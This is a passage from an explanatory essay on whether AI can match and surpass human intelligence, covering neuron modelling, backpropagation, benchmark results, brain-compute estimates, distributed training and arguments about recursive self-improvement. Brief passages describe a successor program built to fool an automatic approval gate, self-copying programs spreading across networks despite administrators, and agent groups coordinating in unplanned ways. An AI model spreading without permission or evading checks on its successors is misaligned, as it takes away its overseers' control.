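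Most of the complexity came from NMDA receptors. These respond strongly to a chemical signal only if the membrane around them is already active, so the effect of each input depends on its neighbours. When the researchers removed the receptors from the simulation, a single layer of 128 units was enough to imitate the simulated neuron.

Beniaguev and his colleagues call their measure an upper bound, because a smaller network that they failed to find might do the same job. It therefore does not show that a neuron is a thousand times as powerful as an artificial one. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues later found a smaller network, which they described in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023). Its memory units fade at different speeds, somewhat as activity in a real neuron does. It predicted the same simulated neuron's spikes equally well with about 8,000 adjustable numbers, compared with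 about 10 million in the earlier network. Much of the neuron's apparent complexity came from using an unsuitable kind of network.

Other evidence suggests that the study understated the complexity. Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025) report in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* that networks of various depths imitated a simulated human neuron less accurately than a simulated rat neuron. The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay pointed out to Quanta Magazine that the original study compared one model with another. Nobody can yet record all of a real neuron's inputs and outputs, so the simulation may leave something out.

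Even a correct count wouldn't tell us how many artificial neurons an intelligent machine needs, because a complicated neuron can do a simple job. Segev wants AI developers to replace each unit in their networks with a small deep network that acts like a real neuron. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls it an open question whether this would bring any computational advantage. Hu and colleagues write that modern AI systems still rely almost exclusively on simple artificial neurons.

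### Emulating a whole brain

A human brain has 86 billion neurons and about 100 trillion connections. Emulating one would require a map of the connections, the strength of each one and a model of how each type of neuron responds. So far, researchers have reconstructed a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. Data on living human neurons are scarce because the tissue comes from patients having surgery for epilepsy or tumours.

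The uncertainty about single neurons also leads to very different estimates for a whole brain. If every neuron needed a model the size of Spieler's, the brain would take about 700 trillion adjustable numbers, while networks the size of Beniaguev's would take more than a thousand times as many.

Both estimates leave out most of what happens when a neuron learns. Beniaguev and his colleagues note that in their model of a neuron, only the input connections can change, while the rest of the network stays fixed. An emulated scientist who could not form new memories would be little use in a laboratory, so an emulation needs the brain's learning rules as well as its wiring. This makes emulation by far the most demanding of the four options, and no leading AI system has been built this way.

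### Backpropagation

Developers who don't copy a brain still need a way to set their networks' weights. Nearly all of them use backpropagation to solve the credit assignment problem, which is working out how much each weight contributed to the error when a network gives a wrong answer.

Suppose a chain of two artificial neurons receives an input of 1 and should output 5. The first weight is 2 and the second is 3, so the first neuron outputs 2 and the second outputs 6. If the second weight rises slightly, the output rises by twice as much, because this weight multiplies a signal of 2. If the first weight rises slightly, the output rises by three times as much, because the second weight multiplies the change by 3. Backpropagation calculates these sensitivities, starting at the output and working backwards. The training program then reduces each weight in proportion to its sensitivity and to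 the size of the error. With a step size of 0.01, the weights become 1.97 and 2.98, and the output falls to about 5.87.

The correction to the first weight depended on the value of the second. A computer can look this value up, but no known mechanism carries the strength of later synapses back to an earlier one. Francis Crick made this objection in 1989. *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues, 2026) adds that the error becomes available only after a signal has passed through the whole network, when the neurons may already be responding to something else.

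Spikes are another obstacle. Backpropagation uses a measure of how much a neuron's output would change if its input changed slightly, and *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) points out that this is not well defined for a spike. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) says that backpropagation also separates learning from use, which brains are unlikely to do.

So brains probably don't use backpropagation as machines do, but they may get a similar result another way. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* (2025), Francioni, Tang and colleagues looked for such a method in mice. They picked two groups of four or five neurons in each mouse's cortex and used their activity to rotate a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in one group turned the pattern towards an angle that earned a reward, and activity in the other turned it away. All six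 mice learned the task.

When the pattern was moving towards the target, the dendrites of the helpful neurons were more active than the activity of their cell bodies would predict, and those of the unhelpful neurons were less active. When the pattern moved away, the relationship reversed. The mice's neurons therefore received signals suited to their own roles, as units do in backpropagation, rather than one general signal of success. Interfering with activity in the dendrites disrupted learning. But the signals reflected whether the error was growing or shrinking, whereas standard backpropagation uses the error itself. The researchers also could not tell how much the signals change synapses.

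Von Hünerbein and colleagues argue that neurons need dendrites to learn this way, because different branches can keep an error signal separate from the neuron's ordinary activity. Computer models support the idea that local learning can work. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* describes a network that learns across several layers under strict biological constraints. According to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, however, methods like this usually lose some scale, performance, depth or generality.

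Local learning could still save energy, because a chip would not have to store as many intermediate results or move as much data. Hu and colleagues see the clearest benefit on specialised brain-inspired hardware, and they accept that backpropagation remains highly effective on conventional machines. There is little evidence that a machine needs the brain's learning rules to be intelligent.

### Aeroplanes and birds

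People often defend this kind of selective borrowing by comparing AI with flight. The Wright brothers studied birds, tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel and built a machine with wings, but left out feathers and flapping. In this comparison, weighted units are like wings, and spikes and dendrites are like feathers. Airships, which borrowed nothing from birds, had already been flying for about fifty years, much as hand-written chess programs were beating grandmasters while neural networks still performed poorly.

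The history of flight shows that a machine can match a natural ability without copying the animal that has it, but not which parts of a brain engineers can leave out. Lift is a force, so the Wrights could measure how it changed with the shape of a wing. Intelligence has no agreed measure of this kind, so a developer who leaves out dendrites has no equivalent test for whether the network is missing something important. Even in flight, whether a machine matches an animal depends on the measure, since an airliner is faster than a pigeon and carries far more but can't land on a branch.

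Researchers can get partial evidence of how closely a machine must copy the brain by checking whether artificial neural networks and brains develop similar internal representations. They show the same pictures or sentences to a person and to a network, record the activity in both, and test how well one predicts the other. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* describes networks that learned to classify images or navigate and developed units similar to cells in the brain areas that do these jobs. Some of the navigating networks developed something like grid cells, which in animals fire at regularly spaced places. In a more recent preprint, from 2024, the neuroscientist Ev Fedorenko's team found that activity in different networks can be similar and can also resemble brain activity. The team calls this "universality of representation", according to Quanta Magazine.

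These findings are encouraging for engineers because nobody designed the grid cells. If training on a task tends to produce the structures that the task requires, developers don't have to copy them from a brain. But different algorithms can produce similar representations. Some of the resemblance may also come from the inputs, since any system that can tell cats from dogs has to represent them differently. The neuroscientist Thomas Naselaris describes comparing brains with artificial networks as "the myopic leading the myopic", because nobody fully understands either one.

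### What loose copies can do

Without a general measure of intelligence, the most direct evidence is how well present systems do on tests designed to be hard for machines. The ARC-AGI tests use unfamiliar puzzles so that a system can't rely on remembered answers. On the first version, from 2019, AI systems scored below 20 percent until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). The third version consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan their moves. The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people.

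The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that humans could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1 percent in March 2026. By July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16 percent, according to the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026). On a single day in September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

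A harness is the scaffold that connects a model to the games. The 62.7 percent comes from the foundation's standard harness, which does not favour any developer. The higher score comes from a harness with features that OpenAI designed for managing context, the stored information that a model can draw on as it plays. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) explains that even changing a game's description, or whether the system receives images, creates a different test, so a fair comparison between systems must keep these things fixed. The 62.7 percent is therefore better for comparing Astra with other models. But the 37-point gap is also informative, because the improvement came from ordinary software around the model, without making its neurons more like living ones.

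Progress in mathematics has been just as fast. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very difficult problems published by the research organisation Epoch AI. The best score was about 5 percent when it launched in July 2025. Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Epoch declared the test saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best systems. The two scores are not exactly comparable, because Epoch had corrected many faulty problems and reduced the set from 50 to 43 (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, June 2026), but the corrections can't account for most of the rise.

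These results are strong evidence that abstract reasoning doesn't require a close copy of the brain. They are weaker evidence about intelligence in general, because both tests take place entirely on a computer and have definite rules or answers. The ARC Prize Foundation says it is not claiming Astra is an artificial general intelligence.

### What people still do better

People need far less data to learn than large language models, which developers train on more than a trillion words. Someone who read 250 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would need more than 11,000 years to read a trillion. The comparison is a little unfair, because evolution prepared the brain for learning over hundreds of millions of years. The models' inefficiency also seems to be mainly in training. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the new scoring method is meant to compare how efficiently people and machines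 learn, and Astra's scores suggest that a trained system can pick up the rules of a small game quickly.

People also keep learning throughout their lives, while developers usually fix a model's weights before they release it. The scaffold can save notes for later, but saving a note is not the same as learning a skill. Developers could keep training the model, but training on a new task can overwrite the weights that an old one depended on, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In the brain, learning adds and removes the small bumps on dendrites where synapses form, often on particular branches. Hu and colleagues suggest that this helps keep new memories from interfering with old ones.

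This weakness may slow recursive self-improvement more than it limits how capable the systems become, because developers can use an AI system's discoveries when they train its successor. But they have to wait for that training to finish, which lengthens the time between generations.

A system can get a perfect score on a mathematics test without being able to repair a pipe in an old house. Software research also needs little physical skill, so a machine could be good at designing programs without being able to do household tasks.

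### LeCun's objection

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who built early neural networks that could read postcodes, thinks that weaknesses like these come from the basic design of language models. He calls them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he argued that teenagers can learn to drive with only about twenty hours of practice because they already have a world model, an internal understanding of how things behave that lets them predict what an action will do. People build this understanding by watching and acting, and text contains only a small part of it. In LeCun's view, learning to predict words does not teach a system to predict the consequences of actions well enough to plan.

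LeCun has also argued that small errors accumulate when a model writes one word at a time. If each word has a probability e of making the answer wrong, an answer of n words is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. When e is 1 percent, fewer than one in a hundred 500-word answers would be correct.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one. Current systems can check their work, run code and start again, so an early mistake doesn't have to ruin the answer. Their success on long mathematical problems would be very hard to explain if errors accumulated as the calculation predicts.

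The argument about world models is harder to dismiss. ARC-AGI-3 fairly tests part of it, because a player has to learn how an unfamiliar environment works and then plan within it. Astra's scores count against the claim that systems descended from language models can't do this at all, though the test's grids, with their few rules, are much simpler than a busy road. LeCun could also reply that developers now reward their models for successful actions as well as training them on text, so they are no longer pure language models. He may be right that predicting text is not enough on its own, but this would not stop developers who have already added other kinds of training.

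LeCun's own proposal is also an artificial neural network. It would learn from video and other sensory data to predict what happens next in abstract terms rather than pixel by pixel, and would use these predictions to choose its actions. Developers could train it with backpropagation on ordinary chips. If he is right, they need a different kind of network, but not one with spikes, dendrites or neuromodulators.

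## Is there enough computing power, and what does a network add?

Software doesn't have to copy a brain to match one, but the brain is the only working example of human-level intelligence. The amount of calculation it does is therefore a useful guide to how much hardware a machine might need.

### Counting synapses and spikes

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives the fullest estimate of how many FLOP per second would be enough to perform any mental task that a brain can. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts.

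Carlsmith's main method is to count signals. A brain has about a hundred billion (10¹¹) neurons, connected by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. In his summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he assumes that an average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes reach synapses every second. A simple model needs about one FLOP to calculate the effect of each one, and he allows up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated. This gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

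Learning is a large source of uncertainty, although Carlsmith thinks it plausibly fits within the same range. He also expects glial cells, slow chemical signals and electric fields to add little to the total, because they are slower, less precise, less common or less clearly relevant to performing tasks than spikes are. Chirimuuta and Parra would object, because they think a digital machine needs to include these processes.

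Simulating individual neurons may also take more calculation than Carlsmith allows. He notes that if every neuron required a network as large as the one Beniaguev's team trained, simulating the brain could take about 10²¹ FLOP per second. But Spieler's team later found a smaller network with only about 8,000 adjustable numbers. If a computer did two operations for each of these numbers a thousand times a second, for 10¹¹ neurons, the total would be about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. This is still above Carlsmith's range, but hundreds of times lower than 10²¹.

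### Checks from the eye and from physics

Another method starts with a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, and scales up. The roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that the retina's job is to detect edges and motion, and estimated that this takes 10⁹ calculations per second. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times larger, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, which gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the whole brain. But the retina does more than Moravec assumed. Scaling up from artificial neural networks that predict its output in more detail gives an estimate of 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰.

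Carlsmith also scaled up from image recognition. A network that sorts pictures into a thousand categories needs about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, or 10¹⁰ FLOP per second at the human rate of about ten pictures a second. He supposed that fully matching human performance would take 100 times as much, or 10¹² FLOP per second, and that this task occupies between 0.01 and 0.1 percent of the brain. Dividing 10¹² by that fraction gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for the whole brain. He describes his inputs as "very made-up", so the result's agreement with his main range only weakly supports that range.

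Physics suggests an upper limit. According to Landauer's principle, erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, and ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits. An ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could therefore do at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. The limit isn't certain, because the brain may not work by anything like ordinary arithmetic, and in theory a computation can erase very few bits.

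Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. These are estimates of what would suffice, and a design more efficient than the brain might need less.

Later estimates haven't narrowed the range. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, starts from Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ and raises it by a factor of 10 to 100 because the brain is so efficient. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ as a convention and says the question has no canonical answer. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a higher range, about 10¹⁷ to 1.7 × 10¹⁸. But it assumes that neurons fire 1,000 to 2,000 times per second, the fastest they can, whereas Carlsmith assumes they fire at most once per second.

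Estimates of the computing power needed for brain emulation vary much more. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) cite a 2008 range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰, which is so wide because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful copy needs. They calculate that a moderately detailed model of a human brain would need one of the largest AI clusters. That model would still leave out glia and neuromodulators and couldn't form new memories.

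### Brains per data centre

Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its peak. A cluster of 200,000 can therefore do 2 × 10²⁰, and would draw roughly 300 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1, a data centre now owned by SpaceXAI, reached this computing capacity in February 2025. How many brains it could match depends on the estimate:

| FLOP per second for one brain | Brains the cluster could match | Electricity for each |
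|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 20 million | 15 watts |
| 10¹⁵ | 200,000 | 1.5 kilowatts |
| 10¹⁷ | 2,000 | 150 kilowatts |

The cluster uses as much power as 15 million human brains. At the middle estimate, it needs 75 times as much electricity as a brain to do the same amount of computation. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to match one brain would cost 15 cents an hour. At the high estimate it would cost $15 an hour, which is still less than many researchers earn. But if matching a brain took 10²¹ FLOP per second, a single artificial researcher would need five of these clusters and 1.5 gigawatts. Thagard's objection that another material might need too much energy is therefore serious only if the computation required is far above Carlsmith's range.

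Clusters have also grown. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It measures sites in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one H100 (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). In November 2026 the largest site by computing capacity was Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity, and its *AI data centers updates* puts Horinger at 81,000 H100-equivalents. The two figures imply about 1.16 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2, equal to the computing power of more than a million brains at the middle estimate.

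The ranking by electricity is different because some chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware, ahead of Colossus 2 with 946. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Epoch's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. A site may divide its chips among many jobs, so a single training run may use less than the site's total capacity.

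This growth has largely settled an argument Vinge described in 1993. At a workshop the previous year, most participants thought computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. The pessimists thought the brain was up to ten billion times as powerful as existing computers. The fastest computers then could do roughly 10¹¹ FLOP per second, so the pessimists' figure for the brain would be about 10²¹. Colossus 2 has about that much peak capacity, though AI chips reach it with less precise arithmetic.

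### What the count leaves out

If someone shuffled all the weights in a language model, it would do the same number of calculations and produce nonsense. The number of operations per second measures how much work a machine does, but not whether the work is useful. Carlsmith therefore warned that his estimates did not mean human-level AI would arrive soon, since the right software might be very hard to create.

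A chip's speed in practice also depends on how fast it gets data. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing speed has improved about threefold every two years, while the speed of memory reads has improved only 1.6-fold and that of data exchange between chips only 1.4-fold. As a result, processors often sit idle waiting for data, and a real program may reach only a fraction of the peak figures in the table.

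The table also covers only running a finished system. Training takes far more computation because it means running the network on a huge number of examples. According to Carlsmith, the image-recognition network ResNet-152 uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture, but training it took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a billion times as much.

Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so at the middle estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a thirty-year-old's brain has done about 10²⁴ FLOP. *GATE* estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, took about 10²⁵. GPT-4's training therefore used about ten times as much computation as the thirty-year-old's brain, yet GPT-4 was still worse at many tasks. Either its training used compute much less efficiently than a brain does, or the middle estimate for the brain is too low. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the brain would have done about ten times as much computation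 as GPT-4's training.

### Copying what one system has learned

Training a model is expensive, but developers have to do it only once. The weights are a file, and any computer with enough memory can run a copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a connection of 100 gigabits per second can send in under three minutes. Educating a person to replace a human expert takes twenty years or more.

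Suppose a model uses 100 billion weights for each word it writes, with two operations per weight, and writes 50 words a second. It needs 10¹³ FLOP per second, so the cluster of 200,000 chips could in theory run 20 million copies at once. Memory limits would make the real number much lower, but even a hundredth of that theoretical number would be 200,000 copies running continuously. But more copies do not mean more kinds of ability. Copies with the same weights tend to have the same blind spots, so having another copy check the work is less useful than having a colleague with different training check it.

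It isn't obvious how to count such a population. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, points out that one model on one group of chips might act as a hundred different virtual friends. He counts the roles that AI systems fill, and includes only systems with enough features such as stable goals, a consistent personality and general intelligence. He expects there could be hundreds of millions of these by the early 2030s, and that demand will limit their number more than compute will. In his median forecast most are companions and assistants, so the total is a poor guide to how many will be researchers.

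Networks also let copies of a model pool what they learn. If two copies train on different data, a program can average the changes in their weights and give both copies the result. Developers already do this whenever they train a large model on many chips. Two people who study different books can't transfer the changes in their synapses to each other.

### Training across distant sites

In the usual training method, every group of chips holds the same weights, works on different data and exchanges corrections with the others after every step. This requires very fast connections. A model with 12 billion weights takes up 24 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which would take 38 seconds to send at 5 gigabits per second. A training step may last only a few seconds, so chips at distant sites would spend most of their time waiting. Distance also causes an unavoidable delay. A signal needs about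 20 milliseconds to travel 4,000 kilometres through optical fibre, and one H100 could do 20 trillion operations in that time.

Google's researchers developed a method called DiLoCo that lets groups of chips communicate less often:

1. Every group starts with the same weights.
2. Each trains its own copy for a number of steps without contacting the others.
3. Each then sends out the difference between its old and new weights.
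4. A program averages these differences, uses the result to update the shared weights, and sends the new weights back.

If one group raises a weight from 2.0 to 2.3 and another raises it to 2.1, the average change is 0.2. The program then raises the shared weight by an amount that depends on this average and on earlier changes.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, let groups train without waiting for one another. They split the weights into 24 pieces and exchanged one piece at each step while training continued. If a group fell behind or broke down, the rest carried on without it. In a test with a model of 5 billion weights, eight groups needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth and scored about as well as a single synchronised group.

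The method also reduces the time lost when chips fail. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 2.4 million chips has a failure every 13 seconds. In the researchers' simulation, a single synchronised group of this size spent 40 percent of its time on useful work, compared with 86 percent when the same number of chips was split into sixteen separate groups.

Published tests of long-distance training have used fairly small models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model with 12 billion weights that Google trained across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The Photon project trained models with up to 7 billion weights at as many as five sites on different continents, with at most two H100s per site, according to *Accelerating Sharded Data Parallelism at Scale with Federated Learning* (2026). These results show that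 training doesn't have to happen in one building, but not yet that developers could train the most capable models this way. Each group of computers also needs enough memory for a whole copy of the model, so a program could not train a large successor this way just by spreading to millions of home computers.

### A thousand workers on one job

Even with perfect connections, more workers help only with work that they can divide. Suppose a job takes one worker 100 hours, and 5 of those hours are steps that must be done in order. A thousand workers can finish the other 95 hours of work in about six minutes, but the whole job still takes a little over 5 hours, which is 19.6 times as fast as one worker. A hundred workers would be 16.8 times as fast, and no number of workers could be more than 20 times as fast.

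This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If s is the share of the work that must happen in sequence and n is the number of workers, then:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

The formula ignores the time workers spend coordinating, so the real speed-up is usually smaller.

A large population of agents can partly get around the limit. A thousand agents could work on a thousand separate projects and finish them all in 100 hours, but this doesn't help when each project depends on the result of the last. Agents that think ten times faster would also shorten the sequential steps that consist of thinking, but not the wait for a training run to finish. So copying a system can increase the amount of research in each generation far more than it reduces the generation time.

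### Could a network wake up by itself?

In one of Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence, large networks and their users would "wake up" without needing any of this engineering. He wrote that if networks spread into enough everyday devices, it might seem as if our artefacts as a whole had suddenly wakened.

Leaving consciousness aside, a network that woke up would have to start solving problems that nobody had built it to solve. To learn to do this, it would need parts that change with experience and keep the changes, a measure of success, and a process that uses the measure to change the right parts. Training supplies the last two for a language model, and evolution supplied them for animals.

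The internet has billions of connected parts, but its designers built it to deliver data unchanged. Some of its software adapts, for example by sending traffic around a broken link. That software is designed to improve delivery, so better adaptation makes the network better at delivering data, not at mathematics. Adding connections doesn't create a different objective. Even an artificial neural network, which has all its connections from the start, can't do anything useful with random weights until someone trains it.

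Natural selection can produce intelligence without anyone choosing an objective, so in principle programs that copied themselves with small errors could evolve on a network. But most random changes to a program break it, and administrators try to delete software that spreads without permission. Selection would also favour programs that spread well, which might never require general intelligence. The internet has grown enormously since 1993 with no sign of this happening. That is only modest evidence against the hypothesis, since evolution can be slow, but the lack of a suitable learning process is a strong reason to doubt it.

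The suggestion is more plausible if the users count as part of the system. People bring their own goals and ability to learn, and a network helps them solve problems none could solve alone, as scientists already do. But this is closer to Vinge's idea of amplifying human intelligence than to a machine that wakes up, and the people still think at human speed.

Unlike an ordinary network, an engineered group of AI agents runs on models that developers have already trained, and a scaffold gives each agent a task, tools and a way to exchange messages. One agent may divide up the work while another tests the results. In 2026 some groups of agents also coordinated in ways nobody had planned, but they were trained systems already pursuing tasks, and connecting them only let them combine abilities they already had.

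## Can a program make a program better than itself?

An intelligence explosion requires an AI system to help build a successor more capable than itself. Many people feel this is impossible, because it seems that a maker must already have whatever it puts into the thing it makes.

The mathematician John von Neumann explained the reasoning behind this feeling in a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. If machine A can build machine B, then A must contain a complete description of B and the equipment to read it and carry it out. A should therefore be more complicated than B, and each generation of machines should be simpler than the last. Von Neumann found this plausible but pointed out that living things contradict it. Organisms have offspring as complicated as themselves, and evolution has produced complicated organisms from simpler ones.

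### Von Neumann's threshold

To resolve the conflict, he designed a machine that builds machines. It sits in a reservoir with a large supply of about a dozen kinds of simple parts, and it has four components:

- A constructor builds any machine whose description it receives.
- A copier duplicates any description.
- A controller has the constructor build the new machine, puts a copy of the description inside it and releases it.
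- A description covers the constructor, the copier and the controller.

The result is a complete copy of the original machine. The description doesn't have to describe itself, because the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. The constructor can also build machines larger than itself, since a longer description supplies the extra complexity.

A random change to the description passes to the offspring. Most such changes would be fatal. But if the description also covers an additional device, a change to that part alters the device and leaves the machine able to reproduce. Von Neumann concluded that machines below a certain level of complication can only make simpler machines, while those above it can make equally or more complicated ones. He wrote in a posthumous book that above this level the process "can become explosive" (quoted in Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026, *Self-Referential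 Introspection in Large Language Models*). According to Binghamton University's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he wanted to know how complex something must be to evolve by natural selection. He wasn't much interested in copying alone, which even crystals can do.

Warren McCulloch, co-inventor of the artificial neuron, described the proposal in 1952. He agreed that the usual limit disappears once a machine is complicated enough, and added that a machine able to learn could make other machines better adapted to their environment. This comes close to the argument Good made thirteen years later.

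Above the threshold, complexity can increase from one generation to the next, but this doesn't establish how fast it would increase or whether the more complicated machines would be more capable. Nothing in von Neumann's design makes good changes more likely than bad ones. In evolution, natural selection favors the good changes, but an engineered system needs some other way to distinguish good changes from bad ones.

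Zhang and his co-authors suggest that language models face a similar threshold. They think a system may need a sufficiently complete description of itself, which current models lack, to keep improving itself without outside help. This seems more relevant to a system that rewrites itself than to one that helps build a different successor, because a model can improve the training code for the next model without any description of its own weights.

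### Makers that were surpassed

Evolution also shows that a maker needn't be as clever as what it makes, since natural selection has no intelligence at all. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky mocks the objection that all later abilities were already implicit in the first living cell, summarizing its reasoning as "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist".

A more familiar example is the checkers program that Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote in the 1950s. He gave it the rules and a way to learn, and it practised until it played better than he did. But Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, notes that researchers have since solved checkers completely, so no program can improve on the best possible play.

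A compiler, which translates source code into a form that a computer can run, can improve itself. Yampolskiy imagines a compiler that makes programs faster and is applied to its own code. The first round might make it 20 percent faster and the second 3 percent, and after a few more rounds the gains would stop. Each faster version still uses the same techniques, so it soon has nothing left to change and would have to find new techniques to keep improving.

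### What Rice's theorem rules out

A theorem that Henry Rice proved in 1953 seems to make it impossible to recognise an improvement. It applies to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as answering 1 when the input is 0. No procedure can correctly determine, for every program and in finite time, whether the program has that property. Running the program isn't enough, because a program that has run for a year without an answer might still produce one tomorrow.

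*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) applies this to an automatic gate that approves or rejects proposed successors. Suppose the current program answers 0 and a better one would answer 1. Someone could write a successor that runs the gate on its own code, then answers 0 if the gate approves it and 1 if the gate rejects it. If the gate approves this successor, it has approved a program that is no better, and if it rejects the successor, it has rejected a real improvement. So no gate that always reaches a decision can approve every improvement and nothing else. Adding randomness or hiding the gate's code doesn't restore the guarantee.

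The result applies only to a gate that has to be right about every possible program. A programmer can still prove that a particular sorting routine gives the same results as another in half as many steps. Human programmers also improve software all the time without a general test for improvements.

Engineers can also make the question easier by defining "better" as answering more questions from a fixed list within a fixed time, and having the gate run each candidate. The trick successor then fails because it can't run the whole gate within its own time limit. The difficulty is then choosing a list and a time limit that capture what the engineers care about.

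### The information argument

Another argument against self-improvement uses algorithmic information, also called Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A short program can print a million sevens, so they contain very little algorithmic information. A million random digits contain much more, because a program that prints them almost certainly can't be much shorter than the list of digits itself.

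Now imagine a program sealed in a box with no input and no source of randomness. Anyone who has the original code and knows how many steps it has taken can reproduce its exact state. So after t steps:

information in the current state ≤ information in the original program + about log₂ t + a constant

After a trillion steps, the middle term is about 40 bits, or five typed characters. The program gains almost no algorithmic information, however often it rewrites itself. Some critics conclude that the program can't become more intelligent.

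Yudkowsky replies that algorithmic information does not measure ability. Filling a computer's memory with random digits would greatly increase its information but would not make it better at mathematics. He also imagines a short program that simulates evolution among an enormous number of organisms and prints the winner. The winner contains hardly any more information than the program, but it could be far more capable than the first organisms in the simulation.

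Chess is another example. The rules fit on a page and determine what perfect play would be, so perfect play contains almost no information beyond them, but nobody has worked it out. A program that gets closer to perfect play through calculation becomes more capable without learning anything the rules didn't already imply. Speed also matters, because even if a machine could simulate its successor, the successor might run much faster once built, as the forum post *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self* points out.

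The information limit matters when a program needs facts that don't follow from what it already has. A sealed program can't work out how many people live in Lagos today, however long it runs. So a self-improving system can gain something useful in three ways: by doing more computation, running experiments or collecting data. An AI company can do all three.

A system doesn't gain new data just by producing more output. Zhang and his co-authors review research on model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models lose variety and get worse. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that a system can't improve just by learning to reproduce its own output, and that it also needs a process that proposes changes and judges them by some other standard.

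### The Gödel machine

Proof is the strictest standard. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that rewrites itself only after it proves that the rewrite will help. It starts with ordinary problem-solving software, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the program's own code, what it may assume about its environment, and how much reward each outcome is worth. The machine then works as follows:

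1. The proof searcher generates possible rewrites and possible proofs about them.
2. It looks for a proof that switching to a particular rewrite now would bring more expected reward than keeping the present code and continuing to search.
3. When it finds one, the machine runs the rewrite, which can replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

The machine might find an even better rewrite if it kept searching, so the proof has to show that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber therefore calls the chosen rewrite "globally optimal", although it is optimal only relative to the axioms, the definition of reward and the way the machine searches. If the axioms are wrong about the world, the machine can make a harmful change even though its proof is valid.

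Schmidhuber doesn't think Rice's theorem is a serious obstacle, because a real machine deals with a limited number of events in its lifetime. Some proofs may also be easy. For example, if a change doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes almost no time to make, the machine may be able to prove the change is worthwhile without calculating its exact value.

But finding the proof could take far too long. The initial searcher tries every proof-writing program and gives shorter ones more time. If the programs consist of bits, each additional bit halves a program's share of the time, so a 50-bit program gets about one part in 10¹⁵. Even if that program needed only a thousand steps, the search could take about 10¹⁸ steps, or more than thirty years at a billion steps per second. Schmidhuber treats this slowdown as a constant in his guarantee of efficiency, because it doesn't grow with the difficulty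 of the problem.

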